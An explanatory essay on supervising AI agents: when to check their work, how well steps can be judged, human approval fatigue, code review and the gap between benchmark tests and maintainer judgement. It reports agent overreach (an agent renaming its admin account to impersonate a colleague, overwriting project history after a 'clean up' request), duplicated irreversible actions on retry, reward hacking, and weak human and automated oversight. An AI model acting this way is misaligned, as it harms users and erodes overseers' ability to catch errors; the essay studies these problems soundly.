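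The best time to check also depends on when errors occur. Ord had earlier suggested that an agent's risk of failure is constant throughout a task. He changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton found that the risk declined for every model in the data. If so, the best plan is to check early and then leave the agent alone for longer. Wang and colleagues' study of 95 failed runs fits this. The error that led to the failure typically occurred 18% of the way through, and the visible symptom appeared much later. But they told their annotator, an AI model, to record the earliest fault that contributed to the failure, which biases the estimate towards the start. They also studied only failed runs, so their results can't show how often an early check would interrupt a run that was going well.

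### Checks that take longer on longer runs

In the chaining model, checking a chain takes no longer than checking its last step. The bookshop's final check would then take 2 minutes instead of 10. The expected time would be about 3 minutes at 95% reliability and 10 minutes at 85%, clearly less than checking every step in both cases. This assumption favours long chains more than any plausible change in the agent's reliability would. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that checking could take longer as chains grow, but argue that chaining would still save time as long as the extra checking for each added step takes less time than handling that step separately.

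Some evidence suggests that checking gets harder as the number of steps grows. In an experiment in *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), people who checked an agent's work at intermediate points took 38% less time per check than people who checked only at the end, because they had fewer steps to think about. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a test of how well language models judge an agent's steps, the models were also noticeably worse at finding the first error in the longest quarter of runs.

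If a check takes longer the more steps it covers, the quickest plan is often to check every few steps. Suppose the bookshop owner needs about 1.1 minutes to get into any check, plus about 0.9 minutes for each step it covers. This matches the 2 minutes for one step and 10 minutes for ten. At 95% reliability, the quickest plan is to check after every five steps, which takes about 14 minutes, compared with 17 for checking only the finished result and 21 for checking every step. At 85%, it is to check after every two steps, which takes about 20 minutes. If there were no start-up time and checking took the same time per step at any length, checking every step would always be quickest.

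### Retries that cost something

In the chaining model, only checking time counts. Repeating a failed run adds nothing, which Demirer and colleagues compare to having a flat subscription to an AI service. But a worker who has to wait for the agent also loses time while it runs. In the ten-step example at 95% reliability, that wait cancels the advantage of checking only the final result once each step takes the agent more than about 42 seconds, because the agent repeats whole runs instead of single steps. The wait matters less to a worker who can do something else in the meantime, and who may prefer one long wait to ten interruptions.

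Zhou and colleagues include this waiting time in a rival model. They first watched eight people supervise agents. The participants usually checked whether the result looked right and, if it didn't, went back through the steps to find the first error. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid everything from that point. The model adds up the time these steps take and finds the set of checkpoints with the lowest expected total. For a 16-step image-editing task, that means checking almost every step when reliability is 70% or lower, and only the finished result when it is 99%.

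Zhou and colleagues then tested the recommended checkpoints with 48 people and a simulated agent, on tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Average completion time fell from 265 seconds with only a final check to 229 seconds with intermediate checks, a drop of 13.5%. Intermediate checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Six of each person's seven trials contained an error, whereas at the reliability the researchers had assumed, about a third of runs should have had none. The experiment therefore probably overstates the average saving, since the extra checks only add time when a run has no errors.

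A retry may also fail for the same reason as the first attempt. In the chaining model, every attempt has the same chance of success, so the AI eventually succeeds. But for 18 of the 226 chains in Wan and colleagues' test, all 19 models failed on all five attempts, although a reference solution passed. Wang and colleagues judged that in 56 of their 95 failed runs, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would repeat if someone restored it to an earlier state. For failures like these, the owner gains little from a check that only accepts or rejects. It is more useful to check the plan early and tell the agent what is wrong with it.

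Retries take less work if the worker can salvage part of a failed result, which favours checking only the finished result. Two people in Zhou and colleagues' first study preferred to download a nearly correct document and fix it themselves. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents another economic model, which allows for such partial repair. In that model, cutting the cost of redoing failed work by a fifth made little difference to the quality of the worker's output.

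### Harm that a retry can't undo

The remaining assumption is that a failed run does no damage. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that needed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its last 81 turns waiting for a reply. A final check would easily show that the agent hadn't fetched the code. But starting again wouldn't restore the account's name, and the owner might not think to look for the change.

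Retrying can itself do harm. *UndoBench* (2026) tests how agents recover from faults, such as a lost confirmation after an action has gone through. Wang and colleagues report that agents that simply tried again in this situation duplicated the action in 53% of trials. For a shop, that could mean a second payment or delivery. Giving every request a unique label, so that the receiving system can recognise repeats, removes some of this risk. In another test that they cite, this cut duplicates from 28% to 4%.

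*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that because agents can make such costly or irreversible mistakes, people need to supervise them while they work, not just review the output. That doesn't require a check at every step, because most steps can't do lasting damage. Suppose the sixth of the bookshop's ten steps emails all its customers. At 95% reliability per step, there is a 26% chance that the first attempt has gone wrong by the end of that step. If the owner checks only the finished result, the agent sends an average of 1.67 mailings before the owner accepts one. A check just before the mailing is worthwhile even if the agent is reliable enough not to need checks elsewhere. If a later step fails, the agent should resume after the mailing instead of repeating it. Zhou and colleagues likewise leave irreversible harm out of their model, and suggest compulsory checks for high-stakes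 actions however accurate the agent is.

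## How well can a single step be judged?

A compulsory check before a risky action is useful only if the reviewer can tell whether the action is right. Some steps are easy to judge. Anyone who remembers school algebra can confirm that 5x = 2(3x − 7) leads to 5x = 6x − 14, without knowing what x stands for or why someone wanted its value. But a reviewer can't judge the bookshop's edit without knowing what the "save for later" button should do.

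### Marking mathematics line by line

Most research on checking single steps is about mathematics, where developers use the checks to train AI. Outcome supervision gives the AI feedback only on its final answer, while process supervision gives it feedback on every step. For process supervision, people or other AI models label each step of many solutions, and developers train a separate model, called a reward model, on those labels to predict whether a new step is correct. They can then use it to pick the best of several solutions or to reward another model during training.

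*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared the two methods on primary-school word problems. Annotators saw the problem, a correct solution and the model's solution, and marked the first line with a major mistake. The researchers counted every line before it as right, and that line and every later one as wrong. They dropped about a fifth of the data because some annotators disagreed too often with others or a problem was ambiguous, which left 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions.

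A model that learned only from final answers got 16.6% of the test problems wrong, compared with 14.8% for one that learned to imitate people's worked solutions, which is also a form of process supervision. Their reasoning differed much more. Among solutions with the right final answer, 12.4% of the first model's contained a wrong step, compared with 4.4% of the second's and 3.8% for a model that also learned from the step labels. One problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly answered 12, but in its working it wrote that "there are 2 days in a day".

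Even at this level, annotators often disagreed about which steps were wrong. The 12.4% is an average. It would be 2.1% if a mistake counted only when both annotators marked it, and 22.8% if one was enough.

Reward models trained only on final-answer labels made predictions that agreed with those labels 77% of the time, but with step labels 85% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was simpler for the model than working out the answer, which is slight evidence that checking can be easier than doing. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

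*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, used harder problems and far more labels, about 800,000 across 75,000 solutions. Annotators marked each step positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first incorrect one. The researchers mostly had them label incorrect solutions that the current reward model had rated highly, because those labels would improve the model most. To score a solution, the reward model estimated each step's chance of being correct and multiplied the chances together, as in the formula for a chain of AI steps.

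When this reward model chose among many attempts at each of 500 test problems, it picked one with the right answer 78.2% of the time. On 234 questions from recent exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, it scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for a reward model trained with outcome supervision and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the comparison wasn't quite fair. Process supervision also did better in a smaller experiment where both methods used the same solutions. However, the labels in that experiment came from the large reward model, because human labels would have cost too much.

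Human labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a common one, in which a model completes a solution many times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of completions that reach the right answer. This score isn't a reliable check of the step itself, because a wrong step can score well if the model usually corrects the mistake later. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead gets its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a model that checks proofs in ordinary language.

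### Why DeepSeek dropped step rewards

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried step-level rewards early in developing its reasoning model R1 and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, lists the company's reasons. It was hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and hard to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. A learned reward model would also lead to reward hacking and need repeated retraining. For R1-Zero, the first version, DeepSeek instead used fixed rules that rewarded accurate answers in the right format.

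*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes reward hacking as a model exploiting flaws in its reward to score highly without doing what people intended. DeepSeek saw this happen with a reward model that scored helpfulness. *VeriGate* (2026) warns of the same danger when developers rely mainly on step-level reward models for training, because these models learn from imperfect labels and have systematic errors that another model can exploit.

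DeepSeek's experience is consistent with the results of Lightman and colleagues, who used their reward model only to choose between finished solutions and never to train the solver. A reward model can rank ordinary attempts well and still fail once another model is optimized to score highly on it. Wentworth raises the same objection to human reviewers. Uesato and colleagues did train models on step-level rewards without obvious trouble, but on much easier problems.

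DeepSeek's first two reasons would apply even to a checker that nobody could exploit, and they matter more outside mathematics. According to *PRO-Step* (2026), research on step-level reward models still focuses mostly on formal reasoning, where logic determines whether a step is correct. When an AI looks up information, the checker also has to compare each step with the retrieved text. For agents, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether a single action is correct, so researchers estimate this from the eventual outcome.

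### Finding the first wrong line

*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) describes how researchers usually test step-level checking. The checker must identify the first wrong step in a solution or mark every step as correct. Its score is 2ab/(a + b), where a is the share of correct solutions it accepts and b is the share of flawed solutions in which it identifies that first wrong step. A checker that accepts 90% of the correct solutions and finds the error in half of the flawed ones scores about 64%, while one that accepts every solution scores zero because b is zero.

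*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that step-level reward models typically fail on problems harder than those in the standard school and competition datasets. The cited findings also show these models doing worse than general language models simply told to criticise each step.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) tested both kinds of checker on very difficult mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-5 stood out for accurately labelling steps and finding the first error. Several large open models were fairly good at labelling steps but worse at finding the first error. The ranking roughly followed the models' ability to solve such problems, and the paper suggests that a checker may need some of that ability. If so, more recent models should be better checkers, but someone who delegates a proof because they can't follow the subject probably couldn't check it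 line by line. However, the evidence is only a correlation, and stronger models tend to be better at most things.

A line of a proof can't be judged entirely on its own. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) instructs an AI grader to confirm that each step is correct and "follows from prior steps". But those earlier steps are on the page, and the rules of mathematics are the same for everyone. Lightman and colleagues point out that when a solution has no easily checked answer, deciding whether it is correct amounts to finding its first mistake, which makes checking the whole the same task as checking the steps.

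Even in algebra, a checker who doesn't know the plan can confirm that a step is correct but can't judge whether it is useful. Lightman and colleagues' annotators could mark a step neutral if it was valid but a poor suggestion, and to recognise a poor suggestion they needed some idea of where the solution should go.

### Following an agent's actions

An agent's actions are much harder to judge just by reading them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* lists what someone needs to keep in mind when approving an action, including the agent's goals, its plan, its progress and what it has already done. Much of this changes while the agent works.

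Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people cope with this when using Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent. Each had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants could read a list of the agent's actions, with explanations and screenshots, but most found it too wordy and repetitive.

One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and made an estimate. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. The agent had also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price, and only two participants noticed. Opening a price page and doing a sum are reasonable actions, so a participant could have approved nearly every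 line of the list and still accepted a wrong total.

For the second study, the researchers replaced the list with three trial designs: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a short text with links to evidence, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants judged 77% of the answers correctly with the list of requirements and assumptions, 63% with the text and 57% with the flowchart. For wrong answers alone, the figures were 65%, 52% and 39%, in the same order. Participants spent almost nine minutes per answer with the list of requirements and assumptions, compared with six and a half with the other designs, including time spent thinking aloud.

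These differences come from only about 35 judgements per design. Each design also had its own three tasks, so easier tasks may explain some of the gap. Eight participants had also taken part in the first study. Still, the participants' explanations fit the ranking. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable, and the flowchart displayed the process most prominently.

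In the third study, twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old display and four with a new one, which showed the requirements and assumptions and linked to the full record of the agent's actions. The table gives the differences as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

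| Measure | Old display | New display | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

With so few people, all three effects are very uncertain. The gain in accuracy is two more correct judgements out of 48. The interval for speed includes the possibility of no effect, and the one for confidence only just excludes it. Across all the answers, including the correct ones, the new display saved an average of 12 seconds.

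The green ticks beside the requirements may have made participants more confident. The researchers wrote the display by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a tick. Participants also tended to check the parts they could judge without knowing much about the rest of the task, such as arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and to miss errors elsewhere.

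### What a 97% approval rate means

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the figure as 97%.

Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, which a careful reviewer would approve too. If 3% of requests were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. So the approval rate alone doesn't show that people have stopped checking, though Anthropic suggests that many approve by reflex. The rate also leaves out actions that users have exempted from approval. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had created a rule that let some commands run without approval.

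An overall approval rate is a poor guide to how often people miss an agent's overreach, as an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) shows. Participants from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails and travel, in which 7 of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the overreaching ones, or about 73% overall. If only one action in a hundred had gone too far and people had behaved the same way, they would have approved about 94% of all actions while still missing 40% of the overreaching ones.

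Measuring the miss rate requires knowing which actions are bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers stopped it, a miss rate of about 86%. Early in a session about 17% of testers stopped the command, but after 50 or more requests only about 5% did. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

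The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. They each saw only one dangerous command, and those who got through 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers to begin with. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was making the automatic checker the default. Even so, these problems are unlikely to explain all of such a high miss rate. Missing context doesn't explain it either, because the commands were clearly dangerous. Most of the testers probably weren't reading closely.

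Developers also report approving actions without checking them closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, not reliably lower than the 67% among everyone else. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that people may repeatedly approve actions out of habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving, not necessarily because they trust the agent more.

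Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of single actions. Perhaps they read plans more carefully, or find them easier to judge because a plan states its purpose. But a plan also contains more to disagree with, and users may reject one just to ask for a small change. Anthropic doesn't report how often the rejected plans were bad.

### Context matters more than length

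A short step can be very hard to check. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". The command is two words long and looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in the file, which the request doesn't show. The paper attributes 31 of the 290 problem reports it analysed partly to uninformative requests like this. By contrast, a competent reader can tell whether a long line of algebra is correct, though it takes more time to read.

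Two actions in Yan's experiment, neither requested by the user, show a similar contrast. Only 7 of the 34 people approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling, but 30 approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. A public post about an empty home looks unwise whatever the plan is. The call looks helpful, and only someone who compares it with the original instructions would see that nobody had asked for it. Some participants may have noticed this and wanted the call anyway, in which case approving it wasn't a mistake by their own standards.

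Anthropic's automatic checker also has trouble with context, though fatigue can't be the cause. It missed 17% of 52 real cases where the agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a pull request, and the agent might take this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The checker could see the user's messages but misjudged how much they allowed.

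Human supervisors also seem to worry mostly about whether an action fits the task. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% because it had changed more than they had asked it to. Only 34% mentioned risky or destructive commands.

So whether someone can check a step depends mainly on how self-contained it is, and less on its length. A step is self-contained to the extent that the checker can judge it from the step itself, the earlier steps in front of them and rules they already know. This would explain why the LessWrong programmer was lost when a colleague wrote the next line of code, even though a line is the smallest unit in the hierarchy. It also supports the third candidate pattern, in which difficulty depends on features of the task that are only partly related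 to its level. The evidence is indirect, because none of these studies varied a step's length and its context separately. Even a self-contained step can only be checked by someone who is paying attention, as Anthropic's testers showed.

People can make a step more self-contained by supplying the missing information. A request to run a script could include the script, and *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that requests show whether an action can be undone. The bookshop's agent could explain that its edit makes books saved on a phone appear on a laptop too, so the owner could judge the edit without reading code. But the explanation would come from the agent whose work the owner is checking. If the explanation is wrong, the owner may approve the edit with more confidence, as participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study did with wrong answers.

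## What do reviewers catch in a finished feature?

A reviewer who waits for the finished "save for later" button can try it out, and doesn't have to guess what each edit was for. The LessWrong programmer found checking easy at this level. Research on code review also finds that reading a finished change takes far less time than writing it. But reviewers miss many faults, and even experts often disagree about whether a change is good enough to accept.

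### What reviewers comment on

Developers say they review code mainly to find defects. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, watched and interviewed 17 developers and testers at Microsoft, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Among both programmers and managers, 44% gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing. But only 14% of the comments were about defects, and most of those were about simple logic errors, such as a wrong condition or a forgotten special case. Twice as many comments suggested improvements that wouldn't change what the code did, such as making it easier to read or deleting unused parts.

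Researchers elsewhere got similar results. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) draws on recordings of nine reviews at a company that makes engineering software and defect logs from 23 reviews by students. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) is a short report on Microsoft's experience.

| Source | What the researchers counted | About faulty behaviour | About readability and upkeep |
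|---|---|---|---|
| Mäntylä and Lassenius, company | 388 findings | about 20% | over 70% |
| Mäntylä and Lassenius, students | 371 findings | 13% | over 70% |
| Bacchelli and Bird | 570 comments | 14% | 29% |
| Czerwonka and colleagues | Comments at Microsoft | about 15% | at least 50% |

Problems with readability and upkeep still cost money. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment that compared two systems with the same functions, one of them badly structured. Adding features to that one took 28% longer, and fixing errors took 36% longer. The bookshop's owner would never notice such problems by clicking the button, so people who try out a feature and people who read its code largely check for different things.

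These percentages don't measure how many bugs reviewers miss. If a programmer has already removed nearly all the bugs, even a perfect reviewer will find few. In both groups that Mäntylä and Lassenius studied, the programmers had tested their code before the review. Bacchelli and Bird sampled only discussions with at least two comments, so they left out any bug that a programmer fixed without replying. A count of comments therefore doesn't justify the title *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*.

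There is some evidence that reviewers find bugs. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an estimate by Boehm and Basili that reviews catch 60% of a product's defects. They also cite several studies comparing review with testing, in which neither method consistently found more functional defects. Today's reviews are usually much lighter than the formal inspections covered in much of this older research, where several people prepared separately and then met to go through the code.

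Bacchelli and Bird think today's reviewers miss the deeper problems. Some of their interviewees complained that colleagues comment on formatting because it is easy. One senior developer had seen reviewers correct the formatting and overlook a security problem. These are anecdotes, but they fit the review comments, which were mostly about small, local matters.

### Understanding someone else's change

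Bacchelli and Bird say this is because reviewers often don't understand the change well enough. They hadn't planned to ask about understanding, but many interviewees named it as their main difficulty. One said the hardest part was "understanding the reason of the change". The programmers in the survey said finding defects took more understanding than any other aim of a review, such as improving the code or keeping the team informed.

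Knowing the surrounding code helps reviewers a lot. In the same survey, 91% of programmers said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said that people who know the files give different feedback, mostly deeper and more detailed. When the written description isn't enough, reviewers run the code, send emails or go to see the author. Bacchelli and Bird report that reviewers talk to the author in person in 20–40% of cases.

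Czerwonka and colleagues found that reviewers made more useful comments on code they had reviewed before. When reviewers had never seen a part of the code, the code's author found only 33% of their comments useful. By their third review of the same part, the figure was about 67%, and by the fourth it had reached the project's long-term average. Some of this improvement may come from selection, since authors probably stop asking reviewers who didn't help the first time. Authors may also fail to recognise a useful comment.

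A finished feature is more self-contained than an edit but much less so than a line of algebra. The bookshop's reviewer can see what the button is for, but to notice that it breaks the gift lists, they also have to know that the lists use the same stored data.

### Quick reviews of small changes

Review takes little time compared with the work it covers. At the company Mäntylä and Lassenius studied, each coding task took 10–150 hours, and seven of the nine review meetings lasted 30 to 90 minutes. Up to four reviewers attended, and they had read the code beforehand, so review took more total time than the meetings alone, but probably still a modest fraction of the time spent writing the code.

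Google has made the process even lighter. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) draws on the records of about 9 million changes from 2014 to 2016, interviews with 12 employees and a survey of 44 who had recently submitted a change. The median change altered 24 lines and had one reviewer. Half of all reviews were over in less than four hours, including waiting time. More than 80% of changes went through at most one round of comments. Developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing.

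All 44 people in the survey agreed that code review at Google was valuable, but only two said that the comments on their latest change had found a bug. The employee who introduced review at Google told the researchers that its main purpose was to make developers write code that others could understand, and many of the changes were so small that they may not have contained a bug.

A change of 24 lines is often only part of a feature. The bookshop's button might arrive as four or five such changes, including one to store the saved books and another to display them. Google's reviewers therefore often judge something between a step and a feature. The tasks at Mäntylä and Lassenius's company ran from 100 to 5,000 lines, so they were closer to whole features, and some could count as small projects.

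### Does splitting a change help?

Reviewers seem to do worse on large changes. Czerwonka and colleagues found that the share of useful comments fell as a review covered more files, although the decline became noticeable only at around 20 files. Sadowski and colleagues cite earlier studies in which larger changes got fewer useful comments and took longer to approve, and Google strongly encourages its developers to keep changes small. But large changes may involve more difficult code, or reviewers may hurry through them, so these correlations don't show that reviewers would find more if developers split large changes.

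di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2018), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, tested this with 28 professional developers and students. The participants first learned their way around a simple computer game of about 3,000 lines by adding three features to it. They then reviewed about 100 lines of changes across seven files. One part of the change gave an enemy in the game new behaviour, and the other moved some code that all the enemies used into one place. Half of the participants received both parts in one pull request, and the other half received two separate pull requests. The researchers had planted three defects, so each group of 14 could have made 42 correct finds.

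| | One pull request | Two pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted defects found, out of 42 | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Average review time | 853 seconds | 802 seconds | 0.66 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if splitting had no effect. Splitting didn't help participants find defects, or at least not enough for such a small experiment to detect. It seemed to reduce false alarms, but the p-value of 0.03 is less convincing because the researchers tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests. In an earlier, smaller study that they cite, students did better on review tasks when the changes were separate, and took about the same time.

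Across both groups, participants missed 47 of the 84 possible finds, a miss rate of 56%, which is only slightly better than the 61% in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, where the unit was a single short function. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the people, code and defects differed, but they give no reason to think that reviewers miss few defects in a finished change. The kind of defect also seems to affect the miss rate a lot. Across the split and unsplit versions of the change, only one of the 28 participants found the third defect.

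Another experiment suggests that the size of a change does matter. *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019) studied reviews by 50 participants. Di Biase and colleagues report that the reviews were significantly more effective on small changes.

The two results are compatible. A small change gives the reviewer less to read, but splitting a large change in two doesn't reduce the total. Splitting also adds work, because the reviewer has to get used to a second pull request. Di Biase and colleagues suspect that this is why participants with two pull requests took longer to find their second defect, though that difference could also have been chance.

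In the earlier ten-step example, checking every step improved quality substantially only if reviewers missed a smaller share of the flaws in small units than in large ones. Di Biase and colleagues found no sign that reviewers do. However, they split the change by purpose, so each part still made sense by itself. Single edits to the bookshop's button would not, and reviewers might do worse with them.

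### Design in code review

A reviewer could find no fault with any line of the button's code and still think its design is wrong. For instance, the button might store saved books separately when the shop already has a wish list that could hold them. Reviewers at Microsoft seldom raised such points. In Bacchelli and Bird's sample, only six of the 78 comments about defects concerned high-level problems, about 1% of all comments in the sample.

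Reviewers can find design problems in finished code, though. At the company Mäntylä and Lassenius studied, reviewers pointed out functions that belonged in another part of the program and sometimes asked for new components, even though the company had held separate design reviews before anyone wrote the code. They also found a few larger defects that did not come from any single line, such as an incomplete feature that would fail in some situations. The students found no defects of this kind, probably because their programs were so small.

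The numbers may be low partly because teams settle the design earlier. People interviewed at Google disagreed about whether to discuss design in code review. Some teams wanted most of the design finished before the first review, while others expected to work it out during the review, and this caused friction. If a reviewer says only after the button is finished that it should have used the wish list, the developer has to redo most of the work. A reviewer who knows this may let a mediocre design pass, which is another reason to check the plan early.

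### When the tests pass and the maintainers say no

Automated tests are the other common way to check a finished change, and researchers use them to score coding agents. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An AI model receives a problem's description and the project's code, and its solution counts as correct if it passes tests that the model can't see.

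In March 2026, METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, published a comparison of these tests with human judgement. It recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in the set to review 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 problems. Maintainers are the people who decide which changes an open-source project accepts. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each change. In the main analysis, the maintainers saw only changes that had passed the tests, and METR assumed they would have rejected all the others.

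Maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after a correction for inconsistent reviewing. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers' decisions than when judged by the tests.

The correction matters because the maintainers were strict with human work too. METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. Without the correction, the average gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate was 35 points.

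To see what this assumes, let p be the share of changes that deserve to be merged. Suppose that maintainers accept 68% of those and a share f of the rest. The acceptance rate r is then

r = 0.68p + f(1 − p), so p = (r − f) / (0.68 − f).

METR's correction sets f, the rate at which maintainers accept bad changes, to zero. If f were 10%, an acceptance rate of 34% would imply that only about 41% of changes deserved merging, instead of 50%, so the correction would overstate the models' performance. It could also understate their performance, because some maintainers may have recognised the human changes, which were already part of their projects, and accepted more of them for that reason.

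Maintainers of the same projects accepted only 68% of the human changes, even though these were finished, working changes that altered about 17 lines on average. Standards may have changed since the originals were accepted, and the maintainers couldn't run the usual automated checks. Many of their objections were probably minor, because they rated 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. Still, people seem to agree less about what makes a good feature than about whether a line of algebra is correct.

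Minor objections don't explain the gap between the test results and the maintainers' judgments. METR repeated the analysis, counting a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The models' scores were still about half their test scores.

### Why the maintainers rejected changes

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes had poor code quality, for example because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something elsewhere in the project. Some didn't properly solve the problem, even though they had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't run any tests themselves, so a few of their judgements may be wrong.

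Human reviewers have always commented most on code quality, which tests mostly don't measure. The bookshop's agent could write a working button for saving books by copying 200 lines of code from the shopping basket. Every test would pass, but the next developer who changed the basket would have to remember to change the copy too.

The mix of reasons varied between models. Reviewers accepted Claude Opus 4's work barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of its failures were only about code quality, while the older model had more often failed the tests. Most of the improvement from Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality. GPT-5 was clearly weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality.

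METR also compared the two standards by how long tasks take people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a person about 50 minutes when judged by the tests, but only about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. These estimates are rough because the problems in the set don't vary much in length. Still, the gap is large, which matters to anyone who uses test scores to decide how much work to hand over.

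METR does not conclude that AI systems can't write acceptable code. Each model had only one attempt, whereas human developers normally get comments and revise their work. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The study covers only three projects and one way of running the models. Its newest model is more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since then. METR found weak signs that acceptance by maintainers was rising more slowly than test scores, but this trend disappeared when it looked only at models that were the best available at their release. The gap between the two could be quite different today.

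### Tests that reject good work

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems from the set that the company's o3 model didn't reliably solve. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or description for 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, which is 16% of the whole set.

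The most common fault was a test that required details the description never mentioned. In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a model that solved the problem but chose another name would fail. Other tests covered extra functions that nobody had asked for. One description covered a single error in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked the fixes for two others.

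When OpenAI put the set together in 2024, three experts reviewed every problem to remove such faults. So it is hard to check whether a test is fair, even for a small change with a clear purpose.

METR found this much less often. In a sample of 27 problems where a change had failed the tests, maintainers judged that the tests had rejected a valid solution in only one. The two results don't contradict each other, because METR's sample was small and not random, and OpenAI deliberately looked at the problems most likely to have faulty tests. If faulty tests are common, METR's assumption that maintainers would reject every failing change makes the gap look somewhat too large. METR estimated this error and found that it made little difference to its results.

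OpenAI also found that every leading model it examined could reproduce some of the original solutions or problem descriptions, presumably because they were in the model's training data. A model that has memorized the official fix is more likely to pass even an unfair test. For both reasons, OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the set.

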